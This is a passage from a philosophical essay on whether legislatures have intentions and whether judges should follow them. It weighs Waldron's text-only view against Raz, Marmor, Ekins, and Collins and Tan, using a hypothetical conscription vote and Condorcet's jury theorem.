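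Such deference is plausible in a disciplined party, where many members vote as their leaders ask. It is less plausible for clause A, because all 66 supporters already have their own readings and only the 33 members who voted against the clause are left to defer. Some of them might accept whatever its sponsor meant, but they seem the least likely to do so, having just lost a vote to her.

Each method of counting has some merit, but the assembly adopted none of them. Its rules set the number of votes needed to pass a text and include no procedure for adding up what members thought the text meant. Collins and Tan make a similar point against theories that build the legislature's intention out of its members' intentions. They see no reason to treat the sum of those intentions as more than a statistical summary, since the legislature's rules do not call for adding them up.

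Waldron could add that the assembly could have settled the question by voting on an amendment to add "and forestry", which any member could have proposed.

Intentionalists can reply that the 66 disagree less than it appears. Goldsworthy, as Tan explains, distinguishes what a parliament communicates from how it expects the law to apply. Tan gives the example of a 1960s parliament that bans discrimination based on sex, gender and race but does not expect the ban to protect gay or transgender people. Goldsworthy would have courts follow the ban as communicated, even if it protects people the members did not have in mind.

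The supporters of clause A may likewise all have meant "agricultural" in its ordinary sense and disagreed only about whether that sense covers logging. They would then share an intention about meaning, but a judge following it would simply look for the word's ordinary sense, as Waldron would already have her do. If the supporters instead had two different senses in mind, as the justices in *Smith* did with "uses a firearm", they would not share even that intention.

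A dictator could leave the same gap by writing "agricultural workers" without thinking about loggers. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts this and concludes that the difference between one lawmaker and many is a matter of degree. People contradict each other much more often than they contradict themselves, so a single ruler is more likely than an assembly to have had a definite intention about a case.

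The members may also know about the split and leave it alone. Each side may prefer to let a court decide, hoping to win there, rather than settle the point and risk losing the clause. If the members then share any intention about loggers, it is to let someone else decide. Grinsell discusses this as an "interpretive lottery" in *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, a review of Ekins's book. Ekins responds that a legislature should not choose such a lottery. Grinsell rightly objects that this does not help a judge whose legislature has already chosen one.

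The split word shows that 66 intelligent people can vote deliberately for the same clause without settling what it means on the point that later comes to court. But none of this proves that legislatures never share an intention about what their words mean. Tan claims only that they sometimes do, and an intentionalist could follow such intentions where they exist and use ordinary meaning elsewhere.

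### What a lawmaker must intend

Joseph Raz argues that a statute must nevertheless be intended, because giving someone the power to make law makes sense only if they make the law they mean to make. If a parliament voted on bills in a language none of its members could read, its votes would change the law, but the members would not know how, and nobody would have much reason to care who won the next election.

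Raz concludes that anyone interpreting a statute should try to reflect the lawmaker's intention. *The Authoritative Intention Thesis* explains that he regards this as a conceptual truth about deliberate lawmaking, not just good advice for judges. The essay describes the thesis as appealing but Raz's arguments for it as unpersuasive.

Waldron could use the three blocs to answer. Suppose 33 more business members replace the country bloc. Clause A still passes by 66 to 33, clause B now passes unanimously, and clause C fails, so the law exempts agricultural workers and students but not parents. Who sits in the chamber therefore matters, even though the original bill matched no bloc's plan. Voters can have good reason to care who represents them as long as the representatives' votes have foreseeable effects on the law. Votes have such effects in the assembly of 99, but not in the parliament with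 the unreadable bills.

Raz's requirement is also much weaker than it first sounds. At a minimum, he asks that legislators intend to make a particular text law, with the meaning it will have when people read it as they normally read statutes in that country. A member can meet this requirement without reading the bill, provided she knows what sort of thing she is voting for and that others will be able to read it. She cannot meet it by accident, and Flanagan cites Raz, along with Gardner's *Some Types of Law*, for the point that someone whose vote is a drunken accident is not truly legislating.

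All 66 supporters of clause A could meet this requirement, whichever way they read "agricultural workers". Each meant to enact the phrase as readers would understand it, though some were wrong about what readers would take it to mean. If a court decides that the ordinary meaning includes loggers, the 40 who read it narrowly will be surprised, but in Raz's minimal sense they will still have made the law they intended.

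A judge learns nothing new about the loggers from this intention, because it is only that she use the usual ways of reading statutes, and she would have started with those anyway.

For the same reason, Waldron can accept most of it. If no one claimed to find any intention beyond Raz's minimal one, Waldron and his opponents would disagree little about how to read statutes.

They would still disagree about why a statute binds anyone. In a closer vote, the losing members do not want the text to become law, so the minimal intention may belong only to the winning side. In a passage Tan quotes from *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron says that citizens owe their respect to the legislature and the procedures that make it up, not "to the majority as such".

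Vraciu shows how a law could bind people without its force depending on anyone's intention. Someone who makes a promise creates an obligation by meaning to create one. But on Vraciu's account, the way a democratic law came about gives judges a reason to apply it, whether or not the lawmakers meant to create that reason. Similarly, when a person collapses in the street, passers-by have a duty to help, though nobody intended to give them one.

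People who have to obey the law may reasonably want a better explanation. Suppose the court reads clause A narrowly, and a logger who has to join the army asks why the state may force him to go. *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* argues that if a statute merely served the particular aims of the legislators who got it through, officials could say only that a majority happened to win the crucial vote, which does little to justify coercion. Waldron cannot tell the logger that the assembly had a purpose in leaving him out, because on his view it had none. He has to explain why losing a vote gives the logger a reason to obey, even though the members disagreed about what the words covered.

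## Why only the enacted text has authority

In *Autoridades y personas*, the Spanish version of his 1995 article *Authorities and Persons*, Marmor takes Waldron's deeper claim to be moral, and warns against reading Waldron as merely doubting that a group can intend something. On Marmor's reading, the number and variety of lawmakers in a modern democracy give people reasons to keep the authority of the law separate from the authority of the lawmakers. If that is right, a judge could discover that the assembly of 99 did have a definite view about loggers and still have no duty to follow it.

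### Deciding together while disagreeing

An army cannot call people up under three different conscription laws, so a country has to settle on one, even though its people disagree about which would be fair. Waldron uses the phrase "circumstances of politics" for situations like this, in which people need a common decision but disagree about what it should be. They would have no dispute to settle if they all agreed about conscription, and they could each follow their own view if they didn't need a common rule. Waldron modelled the phrase on John Rawls's "circumstances of justice", the conditions, such as moderate scarcity, under which people have a use for principles of justice.

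Eisgruber points out that Waldron's argument is close to that of Thomas Hobbes, whom Waldron quotes at the front of *Law and Disagreement*. Hobbes thought that people who disagree about justice will end up fighting, and that they should accept an absolute ruler who can stop the fight. Almost any decision-maker could serve that purpose, but Waldron also wants the procedure to treat people as equals.

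Waldron thinks majority voting does this by giving each person's view the same weight in choosing the group's view. A coin toss also treats everyone alike, but it gives nobody's view any weight, because the result would be the same even if all 99 members changed their minds. Voting also leaves people free to keep disagreeing. A member who thinks an exemption is unjust can say so, vote no, and keep saying so after she loses. If the assembly required consensus, the others would have a reason to press her to hide her opinion.

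On Waldron's account, the logger should accept the words "agricultural workers" because the legislature adopted them in a vote that counted his representative equally with every other member. If he rejects them because his side wanted different words, he is asking for his view to count for more than the views of the people who outvoted him.

Each member has one vote and casts it on the wording of the bill. Suppose the sponsor of that exemption meant it to cover loggers, and a court follows her because she was the sponsor. Her view then decides the question and the views of the other 98 members count for nothing, even though she had only one vote like everyone else. A faction can gain in the same way. If the court adopts the narrow reading because 40 of the clause's supporters held it, two-fifths of the house will have decided a question the house never voted on.

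As Marmor reports, Waldron holds that only the enacted text has authority, even when a majority shares an intention beyond it. The losing members debated the bill and voted under the same rules as the winners, which gives them a reason to accept the text that passed, but not whatever else the winners hoped for.

### Following someone who knows better

Waldron also argues from the quality of an assembly's decisions, using Raz's normal justification thesis. Raz holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people will act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. For example, a hiker who wants to be off a mountain before dark already has a reason to take the quickest safe path. If she doesn't know the mountain and a guide does, she will probably do better by following the guide than by choosing her own path.

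Marmor had used Raz's test in *Interpretation and Legal Theory* (1992) to defend a limited form of intentionalism. He argued that an authority can pass the test by knowing more than the people it directs, or by solving a coordination problem, where people mainly need to do the same thing. Suppose the guide leaves a note saying "wait at the hut", and there are two huts. If the hiker follows the note because the guide knows which hut is safe in a storm, she should try to work out which one he meant. If the note only serves to bring a scattered party together, she should go wherever the others are likely to go.

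Marmor concludes that judges have this reason to consult lawmakers' intentions only where the lawmakers have more expertise than the people they regulate. He doubts that anyone is an expert on moral questions, and he expects the best cases to involve little party politics or ideology. A limit on lead in drinking water might qualify, but much of a conscription law would not, because disagreements about conscription are mostly about fairness.

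According to Marmor, Waldron allows that deference to one member can be right when the whole assembly recognizes her expertise and passes her bill without debate because of it. Marmor expects that he and Waldron would both call such cases rare. Waldron objects that an assembly normally passes Raz's test because of how its members' interests and knowledge combine, so a judge has no single expert to consult.

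Waldron's 1995 essay offers three accounts of how this could happen. The simplest treats votes as reports of people's preferences. If each member votes for what her constituents want, the result can be the option that satisfies the most preferences overall, even though no member has worked out the total or even cares about it. But this goes wrong when people care to very different degrees, because 66 districts with a mild preference can outvote 33 for which the result is ruinous.

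The other two accounts are Condorcet's theorem and Aristotle's idea that a crowd can pool what its members know.

### Condorcet's arithmetic

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that a majority can be more reliable than any of the people in it. Suppose, for example, that each voter is right 60 percent of the time. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

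0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

So the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With five voters, the majority is right if five, four or three of them are:

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.078 + 0.259 + 0.346 ≈ 0.683

The same calculation for other groups shows how much depends on the individual voters:

| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
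|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 51.5% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 51.9% | 31.7% |
| 99 | about 98% | about 58% | about 2% |

If the theorem applied to the assembly of 99, a judge would have good reason not to replace its decision with the sponsor's opinion, because she would be giving up a judgment that is right 98 percent of the time for one that is right 60 percent of the time. But the 98 percent applies only to the question the members voted on, which was whether to exempt "agricultural workers." They never voted on loggers, and on whether loggers are exempt, the sponsor's opinion may be as good a guide as the judge's own guess.

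The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. Voters must choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each must be more likely to be right than wrong and decide independently. If the 99 members sit in three equal blocs and every member votes with her bloc's leader, the assembly effectively has three voters, and its majority is right 64.8 percent of the time rather than 98 percent.

In 2009 Waldron rejected the theorem as the reason people want large legislatures, mainly because Condorcet himself believed that voters become less competent on average as a group grows. Condorcet wrote that "a very numerous assembly cannot be composed of very enlightened men", and thought its members would combine ignorance with prejudice on many subjects. The table shows that if enlarging a group from one person to 99 lowers each voter's accuracy from 60 to 51 percent, the large group is slightly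 less likely to be right than the single person. If accuracy falls below half, every extra voter makes the group less likely to be right.

Marmor has the impression that Waldron would endorse only Aristotle's account. That account doesn't require members to be independent, since they are supposed to learn from each other. A member can also contribute something useful even if she would often vote the wrong way on her own. But Aristotle gives no formula for how much better the group will do.

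### Whose judgment is it?

Marmor argues that if the members pool their knowledge and arrive at a better view than any of them had alone, that view sounds rather like an intention of the group. He agrees that a law could occasionally come about as a market price does, without anyone aiming at it. But he thinks lawmaking would be very mysterious if it always worked that way, since legislators often know what they want and pass a law to get it. Aristotle's account in particular requires the members to share the aim of reaching the best decision they can. Marmor asks why a judge should not defer to the complex intention they arrive at together.

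Waldron argues that a judge who looks beyond the enacted text for the legislature's intentions will find only pieces of its combined judgment. She will read what particular members said while the bill was going through the legislature, when their views had perhaps not yet been combined. The combined judgment is available only in the final text.

Marmor replies that this is sometimes true, but members may also reach a common view well before the final vote. A judge can then treat their speeches as evidence of that view without assuming that any one speech fully states it. He suspects that by this point he and Waldron disagree only about how often deference is worthwhile.

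Marmor is more convincing on this point. Waldron gives judges a reason to be careful with speeches, but his account of pooling does not guarantee that members' views come together only in the text. If the conscription debate had dealt with loggers thoroughly, and members had changed their minds during it, a judge could learn something from reading it. Waldron's argument from equal votes is more secure because it does not depend on what a judge can find out. The sponsor is entitled to only one vote, even if there is a perfect record of her thinking.

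### Maps, machines and deans

In his article, Marmor mainly asks a more general question, whether a norm can have authority that does not come from someone who issued it, and he answers that it cannot. Following Raz, he holds that law must at least claim legitimate authority, that only something capable of having authority can claim it, and that only persons who can communicate with others are capable of having it.

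Waldron rewrites Raz's test for authority without mentioning an author. On his version, a text has authority over someone if she is likely to act better on the reasons that apply to her by following the text than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, a person who has lost track of her credit card spending does better to trust the automated voice on the bank's phone line than her own memory. Waldron also borrows the philosopher Richard Wollheim's idea of a machine that combines citizens' choices into a result by a fixed method. Citizens could treat the result as binding although nobody had it in mind.

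Marmor replies that a road map passes Waldron's test, since a traveller in a foreign country will do better with the map than without it. But if she comes to a road that the map doesn't show, she has reason to suspect that the map is out of date and to stop relying on it. An authority's decisions are different. Marmor says he has good reason to go along with his dean's decisions even when the dean is plainly wrong, partly because this helps to keep the office of dean working. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent because it does not depend on the decision being a good one.

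The phone line gives nobody a reason of this kind. Wollheim's machine might give one, but Marmor notes that a good mathematician could do the same calculation and nobody would think the mathematician was in charge. Any authority the result has comes from the agreed method, which people made.

This is a good objection to the rewritten test, but it is much weaker against the argument from equal votes. A member who is certain the student exemption is a mistake still has a reason to accept it, because it won a fair vote. That reason is content-independent, as Marmor requires. Waldron can also agree that people designed the assembly's voting rules, because a judge who consulted the designers would learn nothing about loggers.

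Marmor also answers the charge that his view cannot explain why legislators must obey their own statutes. He says they make law in an official role, and the ideal of the rule of law gives them reasons to obey it as private persons. He admits that pure customary law fits his view badly, since nobody issues it. He also has a political worry that the further people separate the law's authority from real lawmakers, the easier it becomes to present law as something sublime, or as the "true will" of the people.

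*The Nature of Authority*, a recent book, agrees with Marmor that only personal beings issue authoritative directives. Jotwell's *Another Nail in the Coffin of Intentionalism* describes a different argument for a similar conclusion, which it calls received wisdom. On this argument, law is an artifact, and people make artifacts intentionally and for a purpose, so unintentional legislation is impossible. The reviewer rejects that conclusion, as the title shows. Waldron could accept most of the premises, since his legislators do mean to make a law when they vote.

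Marmor later moved away from Raz. Marmor (2010) argues that the obligation to obey an authority comes from the institution that gives it power, and depends on people's reasons for having that institution and taking part in it. This is closer to Waldron's emphasis on procedure. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democracy legitimate. For example, a wise dictator who guides people better than they would guide themselves could pass the test without giving anyone a vote. If Raz's test fails for this reason, Waldron can no longer rely on his argument from good judgment, though his argument from equal respect is unaffected.

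### Does disagreement lead to majority rule?

Charles Beitz, a political theorist, objected that equal respect depends on how decisions treat people as well as on how a group makes them. Waldron replied that people disagree about which outcomes show respect, so a procedure that tests outcomes will favor one side of that disagreement. He concluded that in the circumstances of politics people can work only with a narrow idea of equal respect, and he suspected that only majority rule satisfied it.

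Eisgruber calls this a non sequitur. People disagree about what respect requires, including whether it requires majority rule. Choosing majority rule therefore favors one conception of respect over the others, and one that Eisgruber says almost everybody rejects. He also notes that Waldron, answering Dworkin later in the same book, seems to concede that majority rule is not neutral between rival views of democracy.

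Eisgruber finds a stronger argument in Waldron's claim that people are entitled to govern themselves by their own judgments, including their judgments about justice. This claim is openly moral rather than neutral, and some will reject it. Eisgruber objects that it concerns the people, and a legislature is not the people. When he wrote, the United States had more than 260 million people and 535 members of Congress. Voters choose between a few candidates, cannot give reasons on the ballot, and know that their vote will almost certainly not decide the election, so they have little incentive to study the issues.

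Eisgruber's objection concerns whether courts may strike down statutes, and it has less force when a court is only interpreting one. To deny the sponsor special authority, Waldron needs only to say that the assembly decides by equal votes on a text, and that its rules give sponsors no further vote on what the text means. Supporters of judicial review can agree with both points, and neither requires majority rule to be neutral or the best possible system.

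The objection does weaken what Waldron can say to the logger, who had no vote in the legislature. He may have voted against his representative, or supported her for reasons unrelated to the army.

### An argument from fallibility

Vraciu reaches a conclusion close to Waldron's, starting from the fact that people make mistakes. Someone who practises medicine without knowing enough wrongs his patient even if the treatment happens to work, because it could easily have gone badly. Vraciu thinks a judge does something similar when she replaces a democratic statute with a scheme she considers fairer. Her scheme may be fairer, but weighing competing moral reasons is difficult and she could easily have been wrong.

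An arbitrator who chooses between two proposals imposes her own fallible view of which is better. A vote avoids this by giving everyone's judgment equal weight, so nobody has to decide whose is best.

Vraciu argues that the vote must count members' judgments that a certain text should be law, and ignore any wish to impose their views on others. If the law's authority came from what the majority intended, the majority would be imposing its fallible judgment on everyone else. Judges must therefore follow the text's public meaning, and the majority's intention does not bind them even where that meaning is unclear. This holds even if some members misread the text, because they too were trying to judge what it publicly meant. Vraciu makes an exception for laws so unjust that there is little risk of being mistaken about them.

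When a statute's public meaning allows two readings, Vraciu says the judge should choose the one with better moral reasons. Suppose a statute raises the fine for taking a vehicle into a park if the driver has a record of "littering, battery, or assault in a park", and a driver once littered in the street. "In a park" can reasonably apply to all three offences or only to assault. Moral reasons could not justify overriding a clear text, but they are still good reasons, and the judge can act on them here because the text allows either reading.

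An argument about fallibility seems odd if it ends by relying on a judge's moral opinion. Vraciu can answer that someone has to decide and that the text permits either reading. But a judge who knows she is fallible should want help deciding. If a committee spent months studying forestry and explained why loggers ought to be exempt, its report could help her find the better reading. The committee's intention would not bind her, but she would have much the same reason to consult it that Marmor gives for consulting expert lawmakers.

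Waldron's argument from equal votes has a similar gap. A court that follows the sponsor's intentions gives her more influence than her one vote, but a judge who instead settles the question by his own moral views takes that influence himself, though he had no vote in the legislature.

### An understanding that everyone shared

Equal respect might sometimes favor looking beyond the text. Suppose that just before the final vote, the chair of the drafting committee tells the assembly that "agricultural workers" includes loggers. All 99 members are present, accept this, and vote on that basis. The country bloc even withdraws an amendment on forestry because it no longer seems necessary. Years later, a court reads the phrase narrowly because most dictionaries define it that way.

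If the court had followed the shared understanding, it would not have given any member more power than her vote gave her, since every member voted on that understanding. The narrow reading is harder to defend as a way of respecting the members equally. It denies the country bloc something everyone thought it had secured, and the other blocs did not expect that result either.

Waldron could reply that members did not vote for the chair's statement by staying silent. A member who disliked it might have let it pass because she thought only the text would count. The country bloc could also have insisted on adding "and forestry", which would have been easy if everyone agreed. And if courts regularly followed such statements, members would compete to make them, and those with the best chance to speak would gain more influence than the others.

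These are strong reasons for a court to doubt that legislators shared an understanding, but they don't show that it should ignore an understanding they did share. Waldron's own exception for a bill passed in reliance on one member's expertise seems to support this, since there too the whole assembly accepts guidance that it has not written into the text.

The better reason for keeping to the text in such a case is fairness to people outside the chamber, who must obey the law but may never have heard the chair's statement. How much this matters depends on how the understanding would affect them. A logger would probably not object if a court used it to excuse him from the army. But if every member of Congress had privately understood "uses a firearm" to include trading one for drugs, John Angus Smith would have faced a much longer sentence because of an understanding he had no way to discover.

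## The reply that assemblies do have intentions

In *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), Richard Ekins, a law professor at Oxford, argues that a legislature does have intentions, but that they are public. It intends the plan in the bill that was available to its members when they voted. The plan belongs to the whole body, including the members who voted no and those who never read the bill. Ekins would therefore not hold Smith to an understanding that members of Congress had kept to themselves.

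Jeffrey Brand-Ballard, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, called it the most philosophically sophisticated monograph he had seen on the subject. Ekins persuaded him that skeptics should stop saying that assemblies cannot share intentions. But he doubted that the shared intention would help a judge decide a hard case, and the same doubt applies to the other replies to Waldron.

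### A plan the whole assembly shares

Ekins agrees with Waldron that nobody can find a legislature's intention by adding up what its members wanted. In an example that Tan quotes, it starts to rain in a park and several people run for the same shelter. Each person intends to reach it, but the group has no shared intention.

When people act together, each person's intentions depend on the others'. Ekins takes this idea from Bratman, and Grinsell illustrates it with two people making sausages, one grinding the meat and the other stuffing the casings. Each intends to do her part of the shared job and keeps out of the other's way.

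Legislators are not much like a group working toward a shared goal, since half of them may be trying to defeat the bill. Ekins answers that all legislators share a standing intention to make law through the assembly's procedures. The essay in Law & Liberty describes this intention as a general plan for selecting particular plans. Members must be unanimous about the general plan, but they can disagree about every bill.

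Suppose some friends go to the cinema every Friday and vote on which film to see. A friend who votes for a comedy still intends that they all see the western if the western wins. Similarly, a legislator who votes against a bill wants it to fail, but on Ekins's account she also intends it to become law if enough others vote for it.

The bill gives the members something definite to intend. Ekins calls it an open proposal, because every member can find out what is in it before the final vote. When the bill passes, its proposal becomes the legislature's intention. Individual members' private hopes are, in Ekins's words, "irrelevant to the content of the joint act".

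This account can explain several facts that seem to count against it. A member who hasn't read the bill can still share the standing intention. A member who dislikes part of a compromise can accept it as a side effect, much as a patient accepts that a medicine will make her sleepy. So even the bill that no bloc in the assembly of 99 had planned could be the assembly's own. Skeptics also argue, in Sales's summary, that courts never order legislators to hand over their diaries. Ekins can explain this too, because a diary is not part of an open proposal.

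Ekins writes that "the majority has no authority to legislate" (quoted by Flanagan), and Waldron also thinks that citizens owe their respect to the legislature rather than to the majority. Ekins can therefore accept Waldron's claim that the intentions of individual members carry no authority. He rejects Waldron's other two claims, that the assembly has no intention beyond its text and that a statute can have authority without an intending author.

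The standing intention is believable, but it has very little content. A friend who intends to see whichever film wins has not formed a view about how the western ends. Likewise, a member who votes no intends only that the bill should become law if it passes, whatever it does. To work out what the bill does, Ekins imagines a reasonable sole legislator who attends to the context. As Collins and Tan report, he defines the open proposal as the meaning that this legislator would be likely to intend. In hard cases, the bill's meaning therefore depends mostly on the intentions of an imaginary legislator.

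### Why Ekins rejects the voting machine

Ekins begins his account of lawmaking with a prince who makes all the laws alone, reasoning from ends to means until he has a detailed scheme whose parts fit together. Unlike Waldron, Ekins takes this single lawmaker as his model for an assembly. He thinks a well-run assembly reasons in the same way, and that an assembly is the better lawmaker because it is more open to the public and less likely to become tyrannical.

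If an assembly only processed votes, he argues, its laws would become incoherent. He relies partly on Arrow's theorem, but a simpler problem, which Collins and Tan take from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, shows what can go wrong. A group that votes separately on connected questions can contradict itself even though none of its members does. Suppose a town council of three votes on a flood wall, a school, and a tax that would pay for both:

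| | Build the wall | Build the school | Raise enough tax for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has a sensible view, but the council has ordered two buildings and refused to pay for them. A prince would notice the problem and drop one of the three decisions. Ekins wants legislators to do the same, changing their votes when necessary to keep the group rational. Grinsell thinks it "not bloody likely" that they would.

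Grinsell concludes this too quickly, because a council member who sees an unpaid bill coming has her own reasons to give way. But this also weakens Ekins's argument. If the council votes on the whole package at the end, any two members can stop it, and they don't need a shared mind to see that it would leave a bill unpaid. They may well share the aim of making laws that fit together. Waldron could grant them that aim, but it would not help a judge decide whether Smith used a firearm.

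Ekins also argues that nobody would have a reason to serve in a legislature that was not an agent. People become legislators to change the law for reasons, for example because too many people are dying in drug deals. If the legislature were only a machine for turning votes into law, a member would supply one input and the rules would determine the result, so she would never choose a change in the law.

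Waldron can give the same answer he could give Raz, that a member has reason to care about her vote as long as it has foreseeable effects. But Ekins is right that legislators don't behave like people feeding numbers into a machine. They offer each other reasons and expect these to change minds. Waldron can hardly deny this, since his own case for large assemblies depends on it. But reasoning together doesn't guarantee that the members will agree on what their words cover.

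### Mistakes that judges correct

In 2011 the High Court of Australia called legislative intention, understood as a collective mental state, "a fiction which serves no useful purpose". Ekins and Goldsworthy (2014), in *The Reality and Indispensability of Legislative Intentions*, disagree on both points, arguing that legislative intention is real and that courts cannot do without it. Their argument that it is real fits the theory in Ekins's book that legislators share an intention.

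Goldsworthy presses this second point in his article on Scalia and Garner, who say that legislatures intend only to enact texts. He argues that if they kept to that view, they could not consistently use context and purpose to resolve ambiguities or correct drafting errors.

Drafting errors are the harder problem for Waldron. Suppose a conscription act exempts anyone "listed in section 12", but section 12 is about uniforms and section 21 lists the exempt occupations. Any sensible judge would read "12" as "21". Yet the members voted on "12", and if the assembly meant nothing beyond its words, it is hard to say what the mistake was. Waldron could reply that any reader can see from the rest of the act that the number is wrong, but he would still have to explain why a judge may apply a number the assembly never voted on if only the enacted text has authority.

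It is much more natural to say that the members meant the list of occupations and that the text failed to express it. Waldron should probably concede this. Doing so would barely weaken his argument, because everyone who followed up the reference would have understood it in the same way. Knowing that "12" meant "21" also wouldn't help a judge decide how to treat bartered guns.

Ekins makes a broader version of the argument in a lecture reported in Harvard Law School's *The text alone is not enough*. Judges read statutes using many rules and presumptions that appear nowhere in the text. He thinks the best explanation is that judges use them to infer what change the legislature meant to make. On *Smith*, his example, he agreed with Scalia that trading a gun was not using it in the relevant sense, but disagreed with Scalia's reasoning. Ekins thought the question was what Congress meant by "use",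 rather than what the word ordinarily means.

That difference matters to Ekins's theory of language, but either route leads to the same result for Smith.

### The ideal legislator

Another of Ekins's examples comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who imagined a statute making it an offence "to sleep in any railway station". A tired traveller nods off while waiting for a late train. Ekins agrees with nearly everyone that she has committed no crime. As the essay in Law & Liberty explains, he thinks the legislature took for granted its legal tradition's requirements of a guilty mind and a voluntary act, so a judge who acquits her is not repairing a careless statute.

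This is a sensible way to treat the traveller. But a judge who thought legislatures had no intentions could also acquit her, by reading every criminal statute together with the general rules of criminal law.

Brand-Ballard makes this criticism of the book as a whole. In Ekins's handling of particular cases, he found skilful arguments about how a statute functions, how its parts fit together and what would be good policy. These were arguments from legislative intent only in the sense that a wise and well-informed legislator would have thought of them. He concluded that Ekins had shown "that careful legal reasoning beats careless", and he thought Ekins added nothing by attributing his own good legal reasoning to the legislature. A judge can learn something new from what the legislature intended only where it differs from what an ideal legislator would have intended.

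Ekins places one limit on judges, who must respect the means a legislature chose as well as its ends. A judge who knows that Congress wanted less violence in the drug trade may not punish people the statute doesn't cover just because doing so would further that goal. Waldron would agree, but on the ground that the statute's words bind the judge.

In the Harvard lecture, Ekins warned that a textualist who imagines a "reasonable reader" and ignores the lawmaker "risks remaking the statute" in the reader's own image. But his reasonable sole legislator creates the same danger, since a judge who has to imagine a reasonable person will probably imagine someone who reasons much as she does. Evidence of what the actual legislators were thinking might correct this, but Ekins leaves her little to use because he regards committee reports and floor speeches as unreliable evidence of legislative intent.

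Ekins's theory may still give guidance in some cases where the words do not. Grinsell suggests Indiana's 2015 Religious Freedom Restoration Act as an example. The federal government and other states had similar laws, but on Grinsell's reading of Ekins, only Indiana's permits discrimination against gay people, because the state passed it as a backlash against the gay rights movement. That difference must come from the legislature's intention, since the wording can't explain it.

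If Grinsell is right, legislative intent helps in interpreting this law. But the accusation that the law allowed discrimination surprised some of its defenders, including Governor Mike Pence, who had seen the same proposal in the same context as its critics. If informed people can disagree this much about the plan behind a public bill, calling the bill an open proposal does not settle what it proposes.

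Grinsell mainly objects that Ekins describes an assembly too good to exist. Ekins limits his theory to what he calls the central case, a well-formed legislature whose members want to make law for the common good, and he even expects it to "over-represent virtue". Andrea Dolcetti, among others, questioned this method in a symposium on the book in The American Journal of Jurisprudence. If members of a real legislature do not all share that aim, it is unclear how to identify the legislature's intention under the theory.

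### Counting intentions instead

On Tan's account, a legislature's intention doesn't have to be unanimous. It is whatever enough of the members, such as a majority, intended, and members who haven't studied a bill can defer to those who have. But this doesn't answer the objection that a majority of legislators could agree on what a bill means without the legislature itself meaning anything. Similarly, most lecturers at a law school might prefer black to every other colour, but it would be odd to say that the law school prefers black.

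Tan replies with the example of a group that had no organization. In 1969 police raided the Stonewall Inn, a gay and lesbian bar in New York, and people fought back. One participant remembered that nobody had planned it. But the rioters differed from the people running for shelter from the rain, because someone who threw a bottle hoped that others would join in, and the others were responding to her. The philosopher Christopher Kutz calls the intention to take part in something with others a "participatory intention". Tan thinks that a riot can have a purpose if enough of these intentions overlap, and that legislators have the same kind of intention when they vote.

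Tan identifies the riot's purpose by what enough of the participants intended, rather than only by what all of them intended. The musician Dave Van Ronk apparently joined in at Stonewall because he disliked the police, and not out of deep commitment to gay rights. If the purpose had to be common to everyone, his presence alone would have made Stonewall a protest about policing.

This is a good answer to Ekins, since it shows that people can act together without the tightly connected intentions of the two sausage makers. It is less effective against Waldron. A riot has no rule for deciding what it is about, so an observer can only ask what most of the rioters wanted, whereas a parliament has rules for making decisions. Tan himself calls a parliament a "semi-loose" group, with strict procedures for passing bills but no rules about what members must think of the policies in them. On Waldron's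 view, a statute gets its authority from those procedures.

One of Tan's examples is a 2015 Australian Senate debate about the government's power to help other countries process asylum claims. Senator David Leyonhjelm proposed an amendment to make clear that the new power did not authorize illegal acts. George Brandis, a senior government senator, assured the chamber that the amendment was unnecessary because the bill did not authorize such acts. The opposition accepted his assurance, and the Senate voted the amendment down.

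The debate shows that both major parties thought the bill already ruled out illegal acts, though someone who knew only about the vote might conclude that the Senate had refused to rule them out. This is close to an understanding that everyone in the chamber shared, and it is good evidence that such understandings exist. But Tan has to assume that the other senators deferred to their leaders. The statute would also have helped the judge, because it gave authority to act "without otherwise affecting the lawfulness of that action", so the debate mostly confirms what the text already conveys.

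Tan contests only Waldron's claim that the assembly has no intention beyond its text. He takes no position on whether courts should follow the intention he finds. He also accepts that if enough members voted for a bill to please corporate lobbyists, pleasing the lobbyists was part of the legislature's intent. To exclude such motives from interpretation, he says that only some intentions are relevant, and that identifying them requires a theory of what parliaments and courts are for. But if members intended both a policy aim and a favour to lobbyists, their intention cannot be the reason for courts to follow the first and ignore the second. Tan's reply therefore does not refute Waldron's claim that members' intentions have no authority of their own.

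### A legislature with commitments of its own

In the same year, Tan and Stephanie Collins published a different theory, which rejects aggregation. Collins and Tan list four obstacles that any believer in legislative intent must overcome:

- No cooperation: members do not agree or coordinate on what the text means.
- Ignorance: many members do not know the whole text or have not thought about its meaning.
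- Insincerity: compromises and strategic votes hide what members really want.
- Grouphood: there must be a reason to credit the intention to the legislature, and not just to a number of its members.

The obstacles are a useful way to compare the theories, though Collins and Tan naturally set a test that their own theory can pass.

| | Tan's aggregation | Ekins's shared plan | Collins and Tan's agent |
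|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | Allows disagreement and counts it | Allows it about bills, but not about the aim of legislating | Needs members only to play their roles |
| Ignorance | Needs uninformed members to defer | Lets members adopt a bill they have not read | Needs no member to know the text |
| Insincerity | Must find out what members intended | Ignores private aims, but assumes a sincere common one | Ignores private views |
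| Grouphood | Relies on members' intention to take part | Relies on their intention to act jointly | Relies on the legislature's own procedures |

Collins and Tan begin with functionalism, a common view in the philosophy of mind on which a state is an intention because of the role it plays. A person who intends to eat cake is disposed to put cake in her mouth, believes that she can, and prefers doing so to going without. On this view, any entity with a large enough set of connected states like these can have intentions, whatever its brain is made of and even if it has no brain.

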